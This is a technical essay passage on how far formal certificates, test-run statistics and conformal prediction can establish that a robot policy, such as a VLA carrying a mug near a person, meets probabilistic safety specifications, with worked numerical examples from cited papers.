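Until recently, supermartingale certificates for the whole class of omega-regular specifications could only prove satisfaction with probability 1. The paper by Abate, Giacobbe and Roy extends them to lower probabilities, as does *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, 2025). Each group presents its certificate as the first of its kind. Both groups' programs search for polynomial certificates, and Henzinger and colleagues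 tested theirs on random walks, so this work has so far done more to extend the specifications that can be certified than the robots it can be applied to.

Reinforcement learning may make certificates easier to find. It often trains a value function, which estimates the future reward from each state, giving less weight to later rewards. If the only reward is for being in the goal set, the value rises on average as the robot approaches that set. Subtracting the value from its maximum gives a quantity that falls on average, as a certificate must. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* for policies that satisfy an ω-regular requirement with probability 1. They confirmed the result on small grid worlds, where they could calculate the value function exactly.

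A learned value function would have to be very accurate to preserve the decrease that the theorem guarantees. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step and an expected 200 steps to the goal, that decrease is only about 0.0014 per step, while values range up to 100. An error of 0.0007 in the learned values could be enough to cancel it. The learned function would still need checking at every state.

Xue's paper addresses whether a safe robot might have no certificate at all. It proves that a polynomial certificate exists if the true reach-avoid probability is above the target for every starting state. If the equations of motion are also polynomial and the sets have suitable descriptions, solving a series of increasingly large optimisation problems will eventually find one. The theorem assumes that noise directly disturbs every state variable. It doesn't cover the standard equations for a robot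 arm, where noise acts on the speeds and affects the positions only through them.

### Dividing the state space into regions

The other main approach, according to Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, is to replace the continuous system with a finite abstraction. In an interval Markov decision process, each abstract state stands for a region of real states, and each transition has a range of possible probabilities instead of a single value.

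In the one-dimensional example, let region A contain deviations below 0.5 and region B those from 0.5 up to 2. An arm at x = 0 leaves A in one step with probability of about 0.0000006, while an arm close to 0.5 does so with probability 0.0062. The probability of moving from A to B therefore lies in the interval from 0.0000006 to 0.0062. From B, the probability of a violation in the next step is at most about 8 × 10⁻²⁴.

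A program then calculates the highest violation probability that these intervals allow. For 200 steps, it is below 10⁻²¹, far lower than the bound from x². This method uses only two regions and doesn't require searching for a well-chosen function. The result is still loose because the abstraction doesn't record where in B the arm is. The calculation therefore has to allow for the possibility that the arm's deviation stays close to 2 for many steps, although the real controller would halve it at each step.

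Smaller regions reduce this looseness, but their number grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as with the grids used for certificates. Abstraction has the advantage of not requiring smooth motion. If a mug may stand or fall when released, the program can include both outcomes, provided someone can bound their probabilities.

### A tube around a planned path

Ma and colleagues' method can avoid dividing up the state space. It shrinks every permitted region by a bound on the deviation from the plan. This bound is the width of a probabilistic reachable tube, a region around the planned trajectory that contains the entire real trajectory with a chosen probability.

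The tube stays narrow if the controller makes nearby trajectories converge. Let σ be a bound on the noise strength, n the number of state variables, T the length of the run, δ the permitted violation probability and κ the rate at which deviations shrink. Leaving out constants and a small correction for how finely the proof divides time, the radius is proportional to

(σ/√κ) × √(n + log(T/δ))

Ma and colleagues derive this formula from a supermartingale argument with an exponential-type function. As in the one-dimensional example, the exponential means that the tube widens only slightly as the required probability rises. For a two-dimensional deviation with σ = 1 cm per square root of a second and κ = 5 per second, one choice of the free constants in their full formula gives a tube radius for a 20-second run of 2.5 cm at 99%, 2.9 cm at 99.99% and 3.5 cm at 99.999999%. With a bound based on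 the squared deviation, reducing δ by a factor of 100 would make the tube ten times wider.

*Safety Verification of Stochastic Systems under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied a discrete-time version to a simulated vehicle whose state consists of two positions and two speeds. The vehicle had to avoid an obstacle and then stay in a goal area for ten steps, under random noise and a bounded disturbance. A neural network generated the planned path, and a simple feedback controller followed it. The proof showed that the vehicle would meet these requirements with probability at least 0.9999 over 100 steps.

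The later method also plans the motion and designs the controller. This is circular because the plan depends on the tube's width, the width depends on the controller, and the controller may depend on the plan. The program therefore repeats the three calculations until the margin used in planning is at least as wide as the resulting tube. It also checks the formula only at selected times, although the theorem requires the formula to hold continuously. Ma and colleagues suggest refining the time grid to control this error, but a complete proof requires a bound on what happens between the selected times.

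This is the only one of these approaches with results on a walking robot, and 99.99% is close to what a machine near people might need. But the probability covers random deviations from a plan in a known environment, not a person who moves into the path or a policy that changes the plan every half second in response to new images.

### When the equations come from data

Engineers often estimate a robot's equations of motion from measurements. A proof that uses these equations applies only to the estimated model. To extend it to the real robot, engineers need a bound on the model's error.

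A proof can cover all possible values of uncertain parameters if their ranges are known. Mallik and Žikelić treat each unknown parameter as a state variable that never changes, so an ordinary certificate for the enlarged system covers the whole range. In one of their examples, an unknown push moves an object by up to one unit per step, and the controller can add at most 0.6. For some values of the push, the object moves away from its goal on average whatever the controller does. Their program identifies parameter values for which the requirement holds and values for which it fails, but may leave others undecided. For the mug, the unknown parameter could be the friction coefficient. Each added parameter enlarges the state space, and the algorithms require polynomial equations.

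If the model may be wrong in other ways, the certificate needs a margin for the error. Suppose the real arm's next deviation can differ from the model's prediction by up to 0.01, or 1 mm. The slope of x² is at most 4 between −2 and 2, so by a crude estimate the expected next value of x² could be 0.04 higher than predicted. Over 200 steps this adds 8 to the allowed rise, which makes the bound useless. A more careful calculation includes the controller's correction of the extra error. The largest rise per step is then 0.0101 instead of 0.01, and the bound increases only from 0.5 to 0.507.

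If engineers estimate the error limit from test data, it holds only with some confidence and only for conditions like those in the data. The final claim then needs a confidence level too, even though it rests partly on a proof.

Learned models that predict a distribution, such as video predictors, need a stricter test. If, from every state, the model's probability for any set of next states is within η of the true probability, then the satisfaction probability computed from the model over N steps is within Nη of the true value. To guarantee an error of at most 0.001 over 200 steps, η must be at most 0.000005. Estimating the distribution of future camera images that accurately in every situation a robot might encounter would take far more data than anyone could realistically collect.

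### What VLAs do not supply

All these methods need a model of how the robot and its surroundings move, limits on the noise, and a state description with few enough variables to analyse. Most also need the motion to change smoothly, which it does not do during contact. Chatterjee and colleagues also assume that the noise consists of independent random numbers with known distributions.

A VLA that uses flow matching satisfies that last assumption for its own noise. The other assumptions fail because there are no adequate models of contact, camera images or people. Treating the person as an adversary with limited speed avoids the need for a probability distribution over their movements, but still requires a model of everything else.

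The certificate could be simple. For the mug, V might depend only on the arm's distance from the person and its speed towards them. But the expected value of V after one step depends on which actions the policy may take, and these depend on the camera image. The condition would therefore have to hold for every possible image of a scene in which the person sits, say, 40 cm from the arm.

For a given image, the verifier would have to bound the policy's output over all noise samples, which is infeasible for a network with billions of parameters. An engineer could instead draw 1,000 action chunks for one scene, simulate each and average the resulting values of V, but this would give only a statistical estimate for that scene. Extending the estimate to scenes between the sampled ones would require a useful Lipschitz constant for the whole VLA, which nobody has.

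## How much can test runs establish?

A test run needs no model of friction, camera images or people, because it includes the real ones. Engineers can treat the policy and its surroundings as a black box, count the trajectories that satisfy the specification, and use the count to bound the probability of satisfying it. The calculation is the same for a controller with 275 parameters and a VLA with five billion. However, the number of runs needed becomes very large when violations are rare.

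### From a count of successes to a bound

Suppose a robot satisfies its specification in s of n independent runs. The Clopper–Pearson bound, from 1934, is the probability p_L at which a result at least this good would occur with probability δ:

the sum over i from s to n of C(n, i) × p_Lⁱ × (1 − p_L)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of n. If the true probability is below p_L, a result this good is even less likely, so the bound exceeds the true probability in at most a fraction δ of test series. Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* that this bound achieves the stated confidence for any number of runs, whereas intervals based on the normal distribution can fall short in small samples. For example, after 50 successes in 50 runs, the simplest normal interval has zero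 width and puts the satisfaction probability at exactly 100%.

If every run succeeds, only the last term of the sum remains, so p_Lⁿ = δ. Solving for n gives

n = ln δ / ln p_L

At 95% confidence, the number of clean runs required is roughly 3/(1 − p_L). Fifty clean runs establish only that the success probability is at least 94.2%, as with the four-legged robot earlier. The table gives the number of runs needed for other targets, and how long a robot serving 20 mugs a day would take to complete them.

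| Probability to be shown, at 95% confidence | Runs if none fails | Runs if one fails | Time at 20 runs a day, none failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 29 | 46 | 2 days |
| 0.99 | 299 | 473 | 15 days |
| 0.999 | 2,995 | 4,742 | 5 months |
| 0.999999 | 3.0 million | 4.7 million | 410 years |

A robot also has to be considerably better than the target to have a good chance of passing. If it violates its specification once in 1,000 runs on average, a tenth of the rate that the 0.99 target allows, it has only a 74% chance of completing 299 runs without a violation.

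In *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024) applied bounds of this kind to policies that imitate demonstrations. They tested a robot that had learned to pour ice from a red cup into a sink. It succeeded in 4 of 50 runs when another object on the table was red, and in 38 of 50 when the other objects were not red. At 95% confidence, the lower bounds on its success rate are 3.5% and 64.1%. The second result therefore supports a claim that the robot succeeds at least 60% of the time, but not at least 70%, even though it succeeded in 76% of those runs.

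The randomized bound is slightly tighter than the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is 0.028 for the first result. Adding a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes makes it tighter, but also means that two laboratories with identical results can report different bounds. A regulator may therefore prefer Clopper–Pearson.

### Ten runs in each of 30 rooms are not 300 independent runs

The bound requires every run to be an independent draw from the same distribution. Vincent and colleagues note that changing light at sunset can break this requirement. Repeating runs in the same scene can also break it, and is tempting because setting up a new scene takes time.

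The robot described earlier always fails when the person sits in a low armchair, which happens in one scene out of 20. If a tester draws 30 scenes and runs the robot ten times in each, there is a 21% chance that no armchair comes up. All 300 runs then succeed, and the formula gives a lower bound of 0.99 on a satisfaction probability that is actually 0.95. If the tester instead draws a new scene for every run, the chance of 300 runs without a failure is about one in five million.

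Repeated runs can support a different claim, that the robot is reliable in most individual tasks. In Schnitzer and colleagues' method, the tester draws n tasks at random, runs the policy m times in each and computes a lower bound on its reliability there. A second calculation then bounds the share of all tasks in which the policy reaches a chosen level of reliability, allowing for errors in some of the individual bounds.

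Suppose a company tests its mug robot in 200 randomly chosen homes and wants to show a satisfaction probability of 0.99 in each. Schnitzer and colleagues used an error rate of 1 in 10,000 for each task in their experiments. At that rate, the robot must complete 917 runs without a failure in each home. If it does so in all 200, the company can use their formula to conclude with 99% confidence that the robot reaches 0.99 in at least about 93% of homes. After 183,400 runs, the robot could still fall short of 0.99 in about one home out of 14.

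Such numbers are manageable in simulation. Schnitzer and colleagues applied the method to simulated walking and navigation, varying the robot's mass and size or the instructions it received. They checked the bounds against results from ten million runs per environment, and every bound was correct.

### How laboratories test robots now

Robotics papers commonly report 10 to 60 runs per policy and task, according to *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025). Runs take time because people have to reset the scene after each one and large policies are slow.

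One of the most careful published evaluations is Toyota Research Institute's *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025), which compared policies trained on many tasks with policies trained on one. The team carried out 1,800 real-world runs, 50 for each combination of task, policy and test condition. In simulation, they carried out 200 runs for each combination. The evaluators didn't know which policy they were testing. They ran all the policies in random order from one starting scene before moving to the next, and repositioned the objects by matching the live camera picture to a transparent overlay of the intended scene.

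The team chose difficult tasks, aiming for success rates of around 50%, where differences between policies are easiest to see. At that rate, 50 runs give a 95% interval from about 36% to 64%. Even with 200 simulated runs, the multitask policy with extra training on the task was significantly better than the single-task policy on only 3 of 16 familiar tasks under normal conditions, although it was clearly better across all tasks together. It did worse at turning a cup upside down because the robot never moved from its starting position in 89 of 200 runs. This failure disappeared when the team changed the test conditions.

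The study also measured how reliably people judge the outcome. A second group of reviewers checked about 27% of nearly 2,700 real-world runs and disagreed with the recorded success or failure in 2.3% of cases. That rate of disagreement matters little when comparing policies that succeed about 50% of the time, but it would undermine a claim of 99% compliance, which allows violations in only 1% of runs. For the mug, instruments would have to measure the 10 cm distance, because an observer can't reliably tell 9 cm from 11 cm.

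These evaluations were designed to compare policies, which they do well, rather than to show that a policy is safe enough to work next to someone.

### Stopping when the results look good

The sample sizes above assume that the tester fixes the number of runs in advance. Suppose instead that a company plans 299 runs to show a probability of 0.99, sees one violation, and continues to 473 runs, for which the table allows one. After a second violation, it continues to 628 runs, for which the formula allows two. Each test on its own has a 5% error rate, but a robot whose true probability is just below 0.99 has a 7.6% chance of passing at least one of the first two tests and a 9.3% chance of passing at least one of the three. If the company is willing to continue indefinitely, almost any robot only slightly below the target will eventually pass.

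Statisticians call this error peeking, or p-hacking when it produces a publishable result. A tester can check the results after every run without making this error if the stopping rule accounts for the repeated checks. One such rule uses the gambler's argument from the previous section. The tester starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, after every clean run and by 0.1 after every violation. Each factor is the probability of that outcome for a robot with a violation probability of 0.001, divided by its probability for a robot with a violation probability of 0.01.

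If the true violation probability is 0.01 or higher, the score doesn't rise on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The tester can check the score at any time and, once it reaches 20, declare that the violation probability is below 0.01. This takes 332 runs instead of 299 if there are no violations, and each violation adds about 254 runs.

Snyder and colleagues developed a sequential method for comparing two policies. The tester chooses a maximum number of runs and a permitted error rate, and the method spreads this error rate evenly over the runs. An optimisation program determines whether the tester should stop at each possible pair of success counts. In their experiments, the method needed up to 32% fewer runs than earlier sequential methods.

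Test runs reveal large differences between policies quickly. One policy folded a towel in 56% of 50 runs and a better-trained version in 92%, and the sequential methods could have stopped after 17 to 23 runs of each. These 50 runs used only five starting positions, ten times each, so the comparison strictly applies only to those positions. Small differences are much harder to detect. Two open-source VLAs put a carrot on a plate in 68% and 76% of 100 runs, and none of the methods could detect a difference. By a standard approximation, detecting a real difference of this size with 80% probability takes nearly 400 runs of each policy.

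### Using simulated runs

Simulated runs take little computation, and several statistical methods use them. In statistical model checking, a program generates random runs of a formal model, checks each one against a temporal-logic formula, and stops when it has enough evidence. Unlike exhaustive model checking, this doesn't require storing all the states the model can reach. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 18,000 runs are enough to estimate the probability that a run satisfies the formula to within 0.01 at 95% confidence, however large the model is. Estimating it to within 0.001 at the same confidence takes about 1.8 million runs.

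In *AS2FM*, Henkel, Lampacrescia and colleagues (2025) present a tool that prepares robot software for such checks. It translates the components, the messages between them and the rules that choose the next skill into a network of Markov decision processes. In a case study of a robot arm, the check took less than a second on an ordinary computer and revealed problems in the design. Henkel and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss rare cases.

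The user also has to model the surroundings and the outcome of each skill. For a robot controlled by a VLA, someone would have to enter the probability that each grasp succeeds, and the result would be no more accurate than that number. The person's movements need probabilities too, because a program can't sample a choice without them. The check then covers one assumed kind of behavior rather than the worst case.

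A simulator that records each run's robustness value can provide more than a count of successes. In their work on simulation rollouts, Vincent and colleagues sort the runs by cost and use one of the sorted values as an upper bound on the value-at-risk. For the mug, 299 runs give 95% confidence that the robot will keep at least the smallest observed margin in at least 99% of runs. After 1,000 runs, the fifth-smallest margin gives the same guarantee. These bounds hold for any cost distribution. A bound on the average cost or the conditional value-at-risk also requires a known maximum cost, because otherwise one extremely bad run in a million could change the average by any amount.

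Their paper also warns against testing several policies and reporting the bound only for the best. If a company tests 20 policies that all fall just short of the target, each with a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The simplest correction is to divide the permitted 5% chance by 20, which raises the number of clean runs each policy needs from 299 to 597. The same problem arises when a developer tests many saved versions of one network and releases the one with the best record.

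*ROVER* (Sakano, An and colleagues, 2025) uses robustness values to help a regulator who can't look inside the policy. The regulator writes the rules in STL, collects 100 trajectories and reports the average robustness, the worst violation and the average size of the violations. The developer then retrains the policy. In a racing game, the share of trajectories that obeyed a rule about staying on the track rose from 8% to 99%, but the worst violation was as severe as before.

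Ninety-nine successes in 100 runs establish, at 95% confidence, only that the satisfaction probability is at least 95.3%. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs has about a 90% chance of not appearing in 100 trajectories, and it may not be detectable from the robustness values of those trajectories. All the game trajectories came from one unchanging track. Sakano and colleagues write that their method does not address coverage or rare events, and they leave the choice of test scenes to others.

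### Correcting a simulator with a few real runs

Bounds computed from simulated runs apply to the simulator and may not hold for the real robot. Badithela and colleagues (2025) correct them in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* using a small number of paired runs, which test the policy on the same scene in simulation and in reality.

Suppose the mug robot succeeds in 92% of 10,000 simulated scenes. In 50 scenes run both in simulation and in reality, it succeeds 46 times in simulation and 43 times in reality. The real success rate is 6 percentage points lower, so the corrected estimate is 86%. If the simulated and real outcomes differ in only five of the 50 pairs, this estimate has about 20% less variance than one from the 50 real runs alone, so the tester needs about 20% fewer real runs for the same precision. Badithela and colleagues report reductions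 in real runs of 20 to 25% for a diffusion policy and for π0, an earlier VLA from Physical Intelligence.

The saving depends on how well the simulator predicts individual outcomes, and rare violations remain a problem. Even if simulation and reality match in all 50 pairs, they could still differ in up to 5.8% of scenes, at 95% confidence. To show that the simulator misses violations in fewer than one real run in 1,000, the tester again needs 2,995 paired runs without a miss.

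### Making rare violations common

In simulation, engineers can reduce the number of runs by making violations happen more often and correcting the estimate afterwards. Importance sampling does this by changing the noise distribution. In the earlier example, an arm had 8 cm to spare and a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 cm, so the probability of a violation in one step was 0.0000317. Ordinary sampling needs about 3.2 million draws to estimate this probability with a standard error of 10% of its value.

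The program can instead draw errors from a normal distribution centred on 8 cm, so that half of them are violations. It weights each violation by the error's probability density under the real distribution divided by its density under the shifted one. For an error of z standard deviations, the weight is exp(8 − 4z), so an error of exactly 8 cm counts as 0.000335 of a violation and one of 10 cm as 0.000006. The average weight over all draws, counting non-violations as zero, is an unbiased estimate of the true probability, and about 450 draws give the same 10% precision.

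This works well because there is only one random number and we know which direction is dangerous. A mug run uses 3,200 random numbers for the policy alone. Shifting each by only a tenth of a standard deviation raises the average squared weight to e³², or about 80 trillion, so a few runs would dominate the estimate. The engineer has to find the few combinations of noise that lead to a violation and shift only those.

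Splitting leaves the noise unchanged and divides the path to a violation into stages, such as distances of 25, 20, 15 and 10 cm from the person. When a run reaches a stage, the program saves its state and starts several new runs from there. If there are six stages and one run in ten gets through each, the probability of a violation is one in a million. Under ideal conditions, 6,000 partial runs, 1,000 per stage, estimate this probability with a relative standard error of about 23%. Ordinary sampling would need about 19 million runs for the same precision.

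Splitting suits a policy that draws fresh noise for every chunk, because runs restarted from the same state soon diverge. But it doesn't help with violations that come without warning, such as a mug slipping while the arm is still far from the person. It also requires a program that can copy the exact state of a run, and nobody can copy the exact state of a real kitchen with moving people and sloshing water.

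Both methods depend on a correct noise model. The designers have one for the policy's own noise, but not for friction or people. When these affect the outcome, the methods precisely estimate a probability in the simulator, which may differ from the real one.

### Why testing alone can't show extreme reliability

In 1993, two papers argued that testing alone cannot practically establish the reliability needed from software in aircraft and other systems where a failure can kill. They were Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* and Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. A common target is at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Showing this at 95% confidence takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. Testing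 1,000 machines at once would still take about 340 years.

Butler and Finelli also considered redundancy. If two programs each fail once in 1,000 runs and their failures are independent, both fail in the same run only once in a million. But showing that the failures are this independent takes about as much testing as showing the one-in-a-million rate directly. Two VLAs trained on similar demonstrations may well fail in the same scenes.

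Littlewood and Strigini describe the limit in terms of how well past runs predict future ones. Suppose we consider every value of the satisfaction probability equally likely before testing, as the TRI LBM Team does for its graphs. After n clean runs, the probability that the next m are also clean is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), which is about one half when m = n. A robot that has completed 2,995 runs without a violation therefore has only about an even chance of completing another 2,995 without one.

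A large fleet can collect runs much faster than a laboratory. If 10,000 robots each serve 20 mugs a day, they complete three million runs in 15 days. But the customers are then the test subjects, and the runs are evidence only about the version of the policy that made them.

The main reply to the 1993 argument is that engineers rarely start testing with no knowledge of the system. They may have a proof about part of it, a simple design or years of experience with a similar machine, and Bayesian statistics can combine this evidence with test results. Suppose an engineer is 90% sure that the robot's violation probability is practically zero, and sees a 10% chance of a fault that causes a violation once in 1,000 runs. After 2,995 runs without a violation, the probability of that fault falls from 10% to about 0.6%.

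Littlewood and Strigini accept this reasoning but point out how much the conclusion depends on the prior belief. If the suspected fault causes a violation only once in 100,000 runs, the same 2,995 clean runs lower the probability that the fault exists from 10% to 9.7%. Someone who needs fewer than one violation in a million runs must then get almost all their confidence from evidence other than the tests. A large network trained on demonstrations offers little such evidence, because nobody can inspect its design for faults the way an engineer inspects a short program.

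## Can a statistical guarantee be given for the next individual run?

A bound from test runs describes all of a robot's runs together, but someone watching the arm set off with a mug wants to know about this run. Conformal prediction, a statistical method that Vovk and others developed, comes closer to answering that by combining a forecast for the current run with a margin of error that holds with a chosen probability. But that probability is still an average over many runs, and a theorem limits how far any method can go beyond the average.

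### Turning past errors into a margin

Suppose a predictor observes the first five seconds of a mug run and forecasts how close the arm will come to the person during the other 15. The predictor can be any program, and nobody needs to know how accurate it is. Split conformal prediction adds the margin in four steps:

1. Train the predictor on one set of recorded runs.
2. Apply it to K other runs, the calibration runs, and give each a score. Here the score is the difference between the forecast and the actual closest distance, ignoring the sign.
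3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest. For an error rate δ, take the score at position (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up.
4. Make a forecast for the new run, then add and subtract this score.

With 99 calibration runs and an error rate of 5%, the position is 100 × 0.95 = 95. If the 95th smallest score is 3 cm and the forecast is 16 cm, the prediction set runs from 13 to 19 cm. It contains the actual closest distance with probability at least 95%.

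The proof requires only that the 99 calibration runs and the new run are exchangeable. Their 100 scores are then exchangeable, and the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it is among the 95 smallest with probability 95/100. When it is, at most 94 calibration scores are smaller, so the new score can't exceed the 95th smallest calibration score, and the prediction set contains the actual distance. Ties can only raise the probability that it does.

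A poor predictor makes large errors, so its set is wide. The set is still correct at the stated rate but may be useless. A small error rate δ also requires many runs. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, note that the set is infinitely wide unless the number of runs K is at least (1 − δ)/δ, which is 19 for an error rate of 5% and 999 for 0.1%.

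The scores must come from whole runs, because the steps within a run depend on one another. *ENCP* (Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra, 2026) studies programs that follow written directions through simulated buildings. Calibrating on individual steps usually gave coverage below the target. The paper instead scores each route by its worst step, so the guarantee covers every step of a new route at once. Over 300 random splits of the data, average coverage was within 0.2 percentage points of the target. Coverage was lower in buildings absent from the calibration data.

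### Monitoring a specification during a run

The same method can check an STL formula before a run has finished. In *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2022), a neural network forecasts the rest of the trajectory from the part observed so far. A program then computes the robustness value ρ̂ of the observed and forecast parts together. For each calibration run, the score is ρ̂ − ρ, where ρ is the robustness value of the completed run. A positive score means the forecast was too optimistic. If C is the score at the position given above, then for a new run

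P(ρ ≥ ρ̂ − C) ≥ 1 − δ

Suppose C is 3 cm in the mug example. A predicted robustness value of 5 cm gives a lower bound of 2 cm, so the monitor clears the run. A predicted value of 2 cm gives a lower bound of −1 cm, so the monitor can't clear it, although the run may still satisfy the formula.

The first test used a simulated F-16 aircraft that had to stay above 750 metres for the next two seconds. With 5,680 calibration runs and an error rate of 5%, the bound was correct in 96 of 100 new runs, and no cleared run violated the requirement. Four tests in the driving simulator CARLA combined two controllers with two requirements and used only 200 calibration runs. The bound was correct in 92 to 98 of 100 runs, and at most two cleared runs per test violated the requirement.

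Another version puts a margin around every forecast state and computes the worst robustness value within those margins. This shows which part of the formula is at risk of being violated. But the margins must hold at all steps together, so the method divides the error rate among the steps. For the aircraft's 200 steps, each step gets 0.025%, which requires at least 3,999 calibration runs. The 200 car runs were too few for this version.

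*pacSTL* (Krasowski, Dietrich and colleagues, 2025) computes an interval for the robustness value from reachable sets instead of forecast errors. For a simulated quadrotor, it uses scenario optimisation, which fits a set to random samples, to enclose 1,500 trajectories in an ellipsoid at each time step. It uses another 1,500 trajectories to bound the probability that a new trajectory leaves the ellipsoids at any step. The program then finds the lowest and highest value of each inequality inside the ellipsoids and combines them by the usual STL rules. If the resulting interval contains both positive and negative values, the result is "undefined".

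The formula limited the quadrotor's height and speed. Its robustness interval was 0.035 to 0.131, which is entirely positive, so the quadrotor satisfies the formula with probability at least 0.909, at a confidence of 99.9999999%. Computing an interval directly from the robustness values of the trajectories gave a narrower range, 0.063 to 0.120, with a higher probability of at least 0.978. But engineers can reuse the ellipsoids when the formula changes. Checking a formula took 0.4 seconds with the ellipsoids and 6.6 seconds with the direct method, which spent most of that time generating trajectories.

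Krasowski and colleagues did not compare their results with conformal prediction, because conformal methods for reachable sets generally provide only marginal coverage, which is averaged over both the calibration data and the new run and has no separate confidence level.

### What the 95% averages over

If many laboratories each carry out 99 calibration runs and then one new run, about 95% of their prediction sets will contain the new outcome. But a company that calibrates its monitor once and then uses it for years has only one calibration set, and its long-run coverage may be higher or lower than 95%.

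If the scores have a continuous distribution, the coverage for a fixed set of 99 calibration runs follows a Beta(95, 5) distribution, which has a mean of 95%. Coverage is between about 91% and 98% for 90% of calibration sets. About 44% of companies would get less than the advertised 95%, and one in 40 would get less than 90%. With 9,999 calibration runs, 90% of calibration sets would give coverage between 94.6% and 95.4%.

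A company can also ask for a coverage guarantee that holds for its own calibration set with a stated confidence. Using the 98th smallest of the 99 scores instead of the 95th gives at least 95% coverage with 96% confidence. The simplest formula in the 2024 overview by Lindemann and colleagues uses Hoeffding's inequality for the same purpose, but at 95% confidence it gives an infinite margin until there are more than 600 calibration runs.

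Coverage is also an average over all new runs, including those the monitor doesn't clear, so "95%" is not the probability that a particular cleared run is safe. A violation in a cleared run means the lower bound was wrong, which happens in at most 5% of all runs. If the monitor clears 80% of runs, up to 6.25% of the cleared ones could violate the formula. If it clears only 10%, up to half of them could. Lindemann and colleagues note in a footnote to their monitoring paper that their probabilities are unconditional.

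Errors can also concentrate in certain scenes, as they did for the robot that failed only with the low armchair. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives a medical example in which a doctor's predictions could be right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25.

### Why data alone cannot guarantee 95% in every scene

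Conditional coverage would require the prediction set to contain the outcome with probability at least 95% in almost every individual scene. A method is distribution-free if its guarantee holds whatever the distribution of scenes and outcomes. Barber and colleagues restate a theorem by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman that any distribution-free method with conditional coverage produces sets of infinite expected length in almost every scene, apart from any that have a positive probability of recurring exactly.

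To see why, take one scene and a group of scenes so similar to it that the calibration data almost certainly contain none of them. In this group, the arm might keep 20 cm away from the person or hit them, and the calibration data would look the same. A method that guarantees 95% coverage in both cases must therefore include each outcome in its prediction set with a probability of about 95%. This applies to every possible distance, so the set can't be informative. For the same reason, the method can't give a useful lower bound on the robustness value.

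Barber and colleagues then tried the weaker requirement that the set have 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of scenes. One way to meet it is to run ordinary conformal prediction with an error rate of 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5%. Even if every error falls in the same tenth of scenes, the error rate there is at most 5%.

Their main theorem shows that no distribution-free method can do much better. Let α be the permitted error rate within a group, δ the smallest group's share of scenes, and L(q) the shortest average length of sets with marginal coverage q when the distribution is known. If no scene has a positive probability of recurring exactly, the average length of the method's sets is at least

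the minimum, over c from 0 to 1, of (1 − α)/(1 − cα) × L(1 − cαδ)

For α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, this is at least 0.95 × L(0.995), so the sets can be at most 5% shorter than the shortest sets with 99.5% marginal coverage.

The difficulty is that the groups can be arbitrary. If scenes never repeat exactly, no one can tell from the data whether chance or some small detail of the scene determines the outcome. If details determine it, someone could group together the scenes where the prediction fails, however little they have in common.

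How much a higher coverage level widens the interval depends on how common large errors are. With normally distributed errors, a 99.5% interval is 43% wider than a 95% interval, which may be acceptable. It also needs at least 199 calibration runs instead of 19. To cover every group that makes up one scene in a million, the minimum rises to about 20 million runs.

These results state mathematically how "the robot keeps its distance in 95% of runs" differs from "the robot will keep its distance from this person in this chair with probability 95%". Test data can establish the first claim for the conditions in which engineers collected the data. The second requires an assumption about how this scene resembles the tested ones. Even then, the current mug run could be one in which the robot gets too close.

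### Guarantees for groups and similar scenes

Engineers can give a separate 95% guarantee for each group of scenes, rather than only an average over all scenes, if they choose the groups in advance. For example, they might calibrate separately for armchairs, dining chairs and wheelchairs. Each group needs its own data, however. If armchairs occur in one scene out of 20, collecting the minimum of 19 armchair runs takes about 380 random runs. The robot must also recognise the group before or during the run. The guarantee for armchairs is still an average over armchair runs, so the robot may perform worse with people who lean to the left.

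When a scene belongs to several groups, Barber and colleagues use the largest margin that any of those groups requires. The margins stay reasonably small if the collection of groups is simple enough for the amount of data.

One natural collection consists of all sufficiently large neighbourhoods of similar scenes. This works when a few numbers describe a scene, such as the person's position and head height, but it works badly for raw camera images. If similarity means the distance between two images of 150,528 numbers each, and we assume only that the data are exchangeable, Barber and colleagues' results imply that about 75,000 runs are still too few to improve on the trivial method. Engineers therefore have to decide which features of an image matter, and the guarantee depends on that choice.

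Other methods adapt the width of the set without guaranteeing coverage in each scene. Conformalized quantile regression, for example, predicts how large the error is likely to be and widens the set in difficult scenes. Lindemann and colleagues explain in their overview that the method's formal guarantee remains marginal. Its errors may be spread more evenly across scenes in practice, but this needs to be checked.

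Further assumptions can produce stronger results. If the distribution of outcomes changes smoothly from one scene to the next, coverage in individual scenes can approach the target as data grows. Smoothness is hard to defend for a mug released at the edge of a tray, because a millimetre's difference in position can determine whether it falls. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) describes a method by Zhang and Candès that achieves approximate conditional coverage if the scores follow a mixture distribution.

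All these guarantees also assume that new runs resemble the calibration runs, although there are methods for when the distribution changes, such as the one in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023).

### Alarms for VLAs

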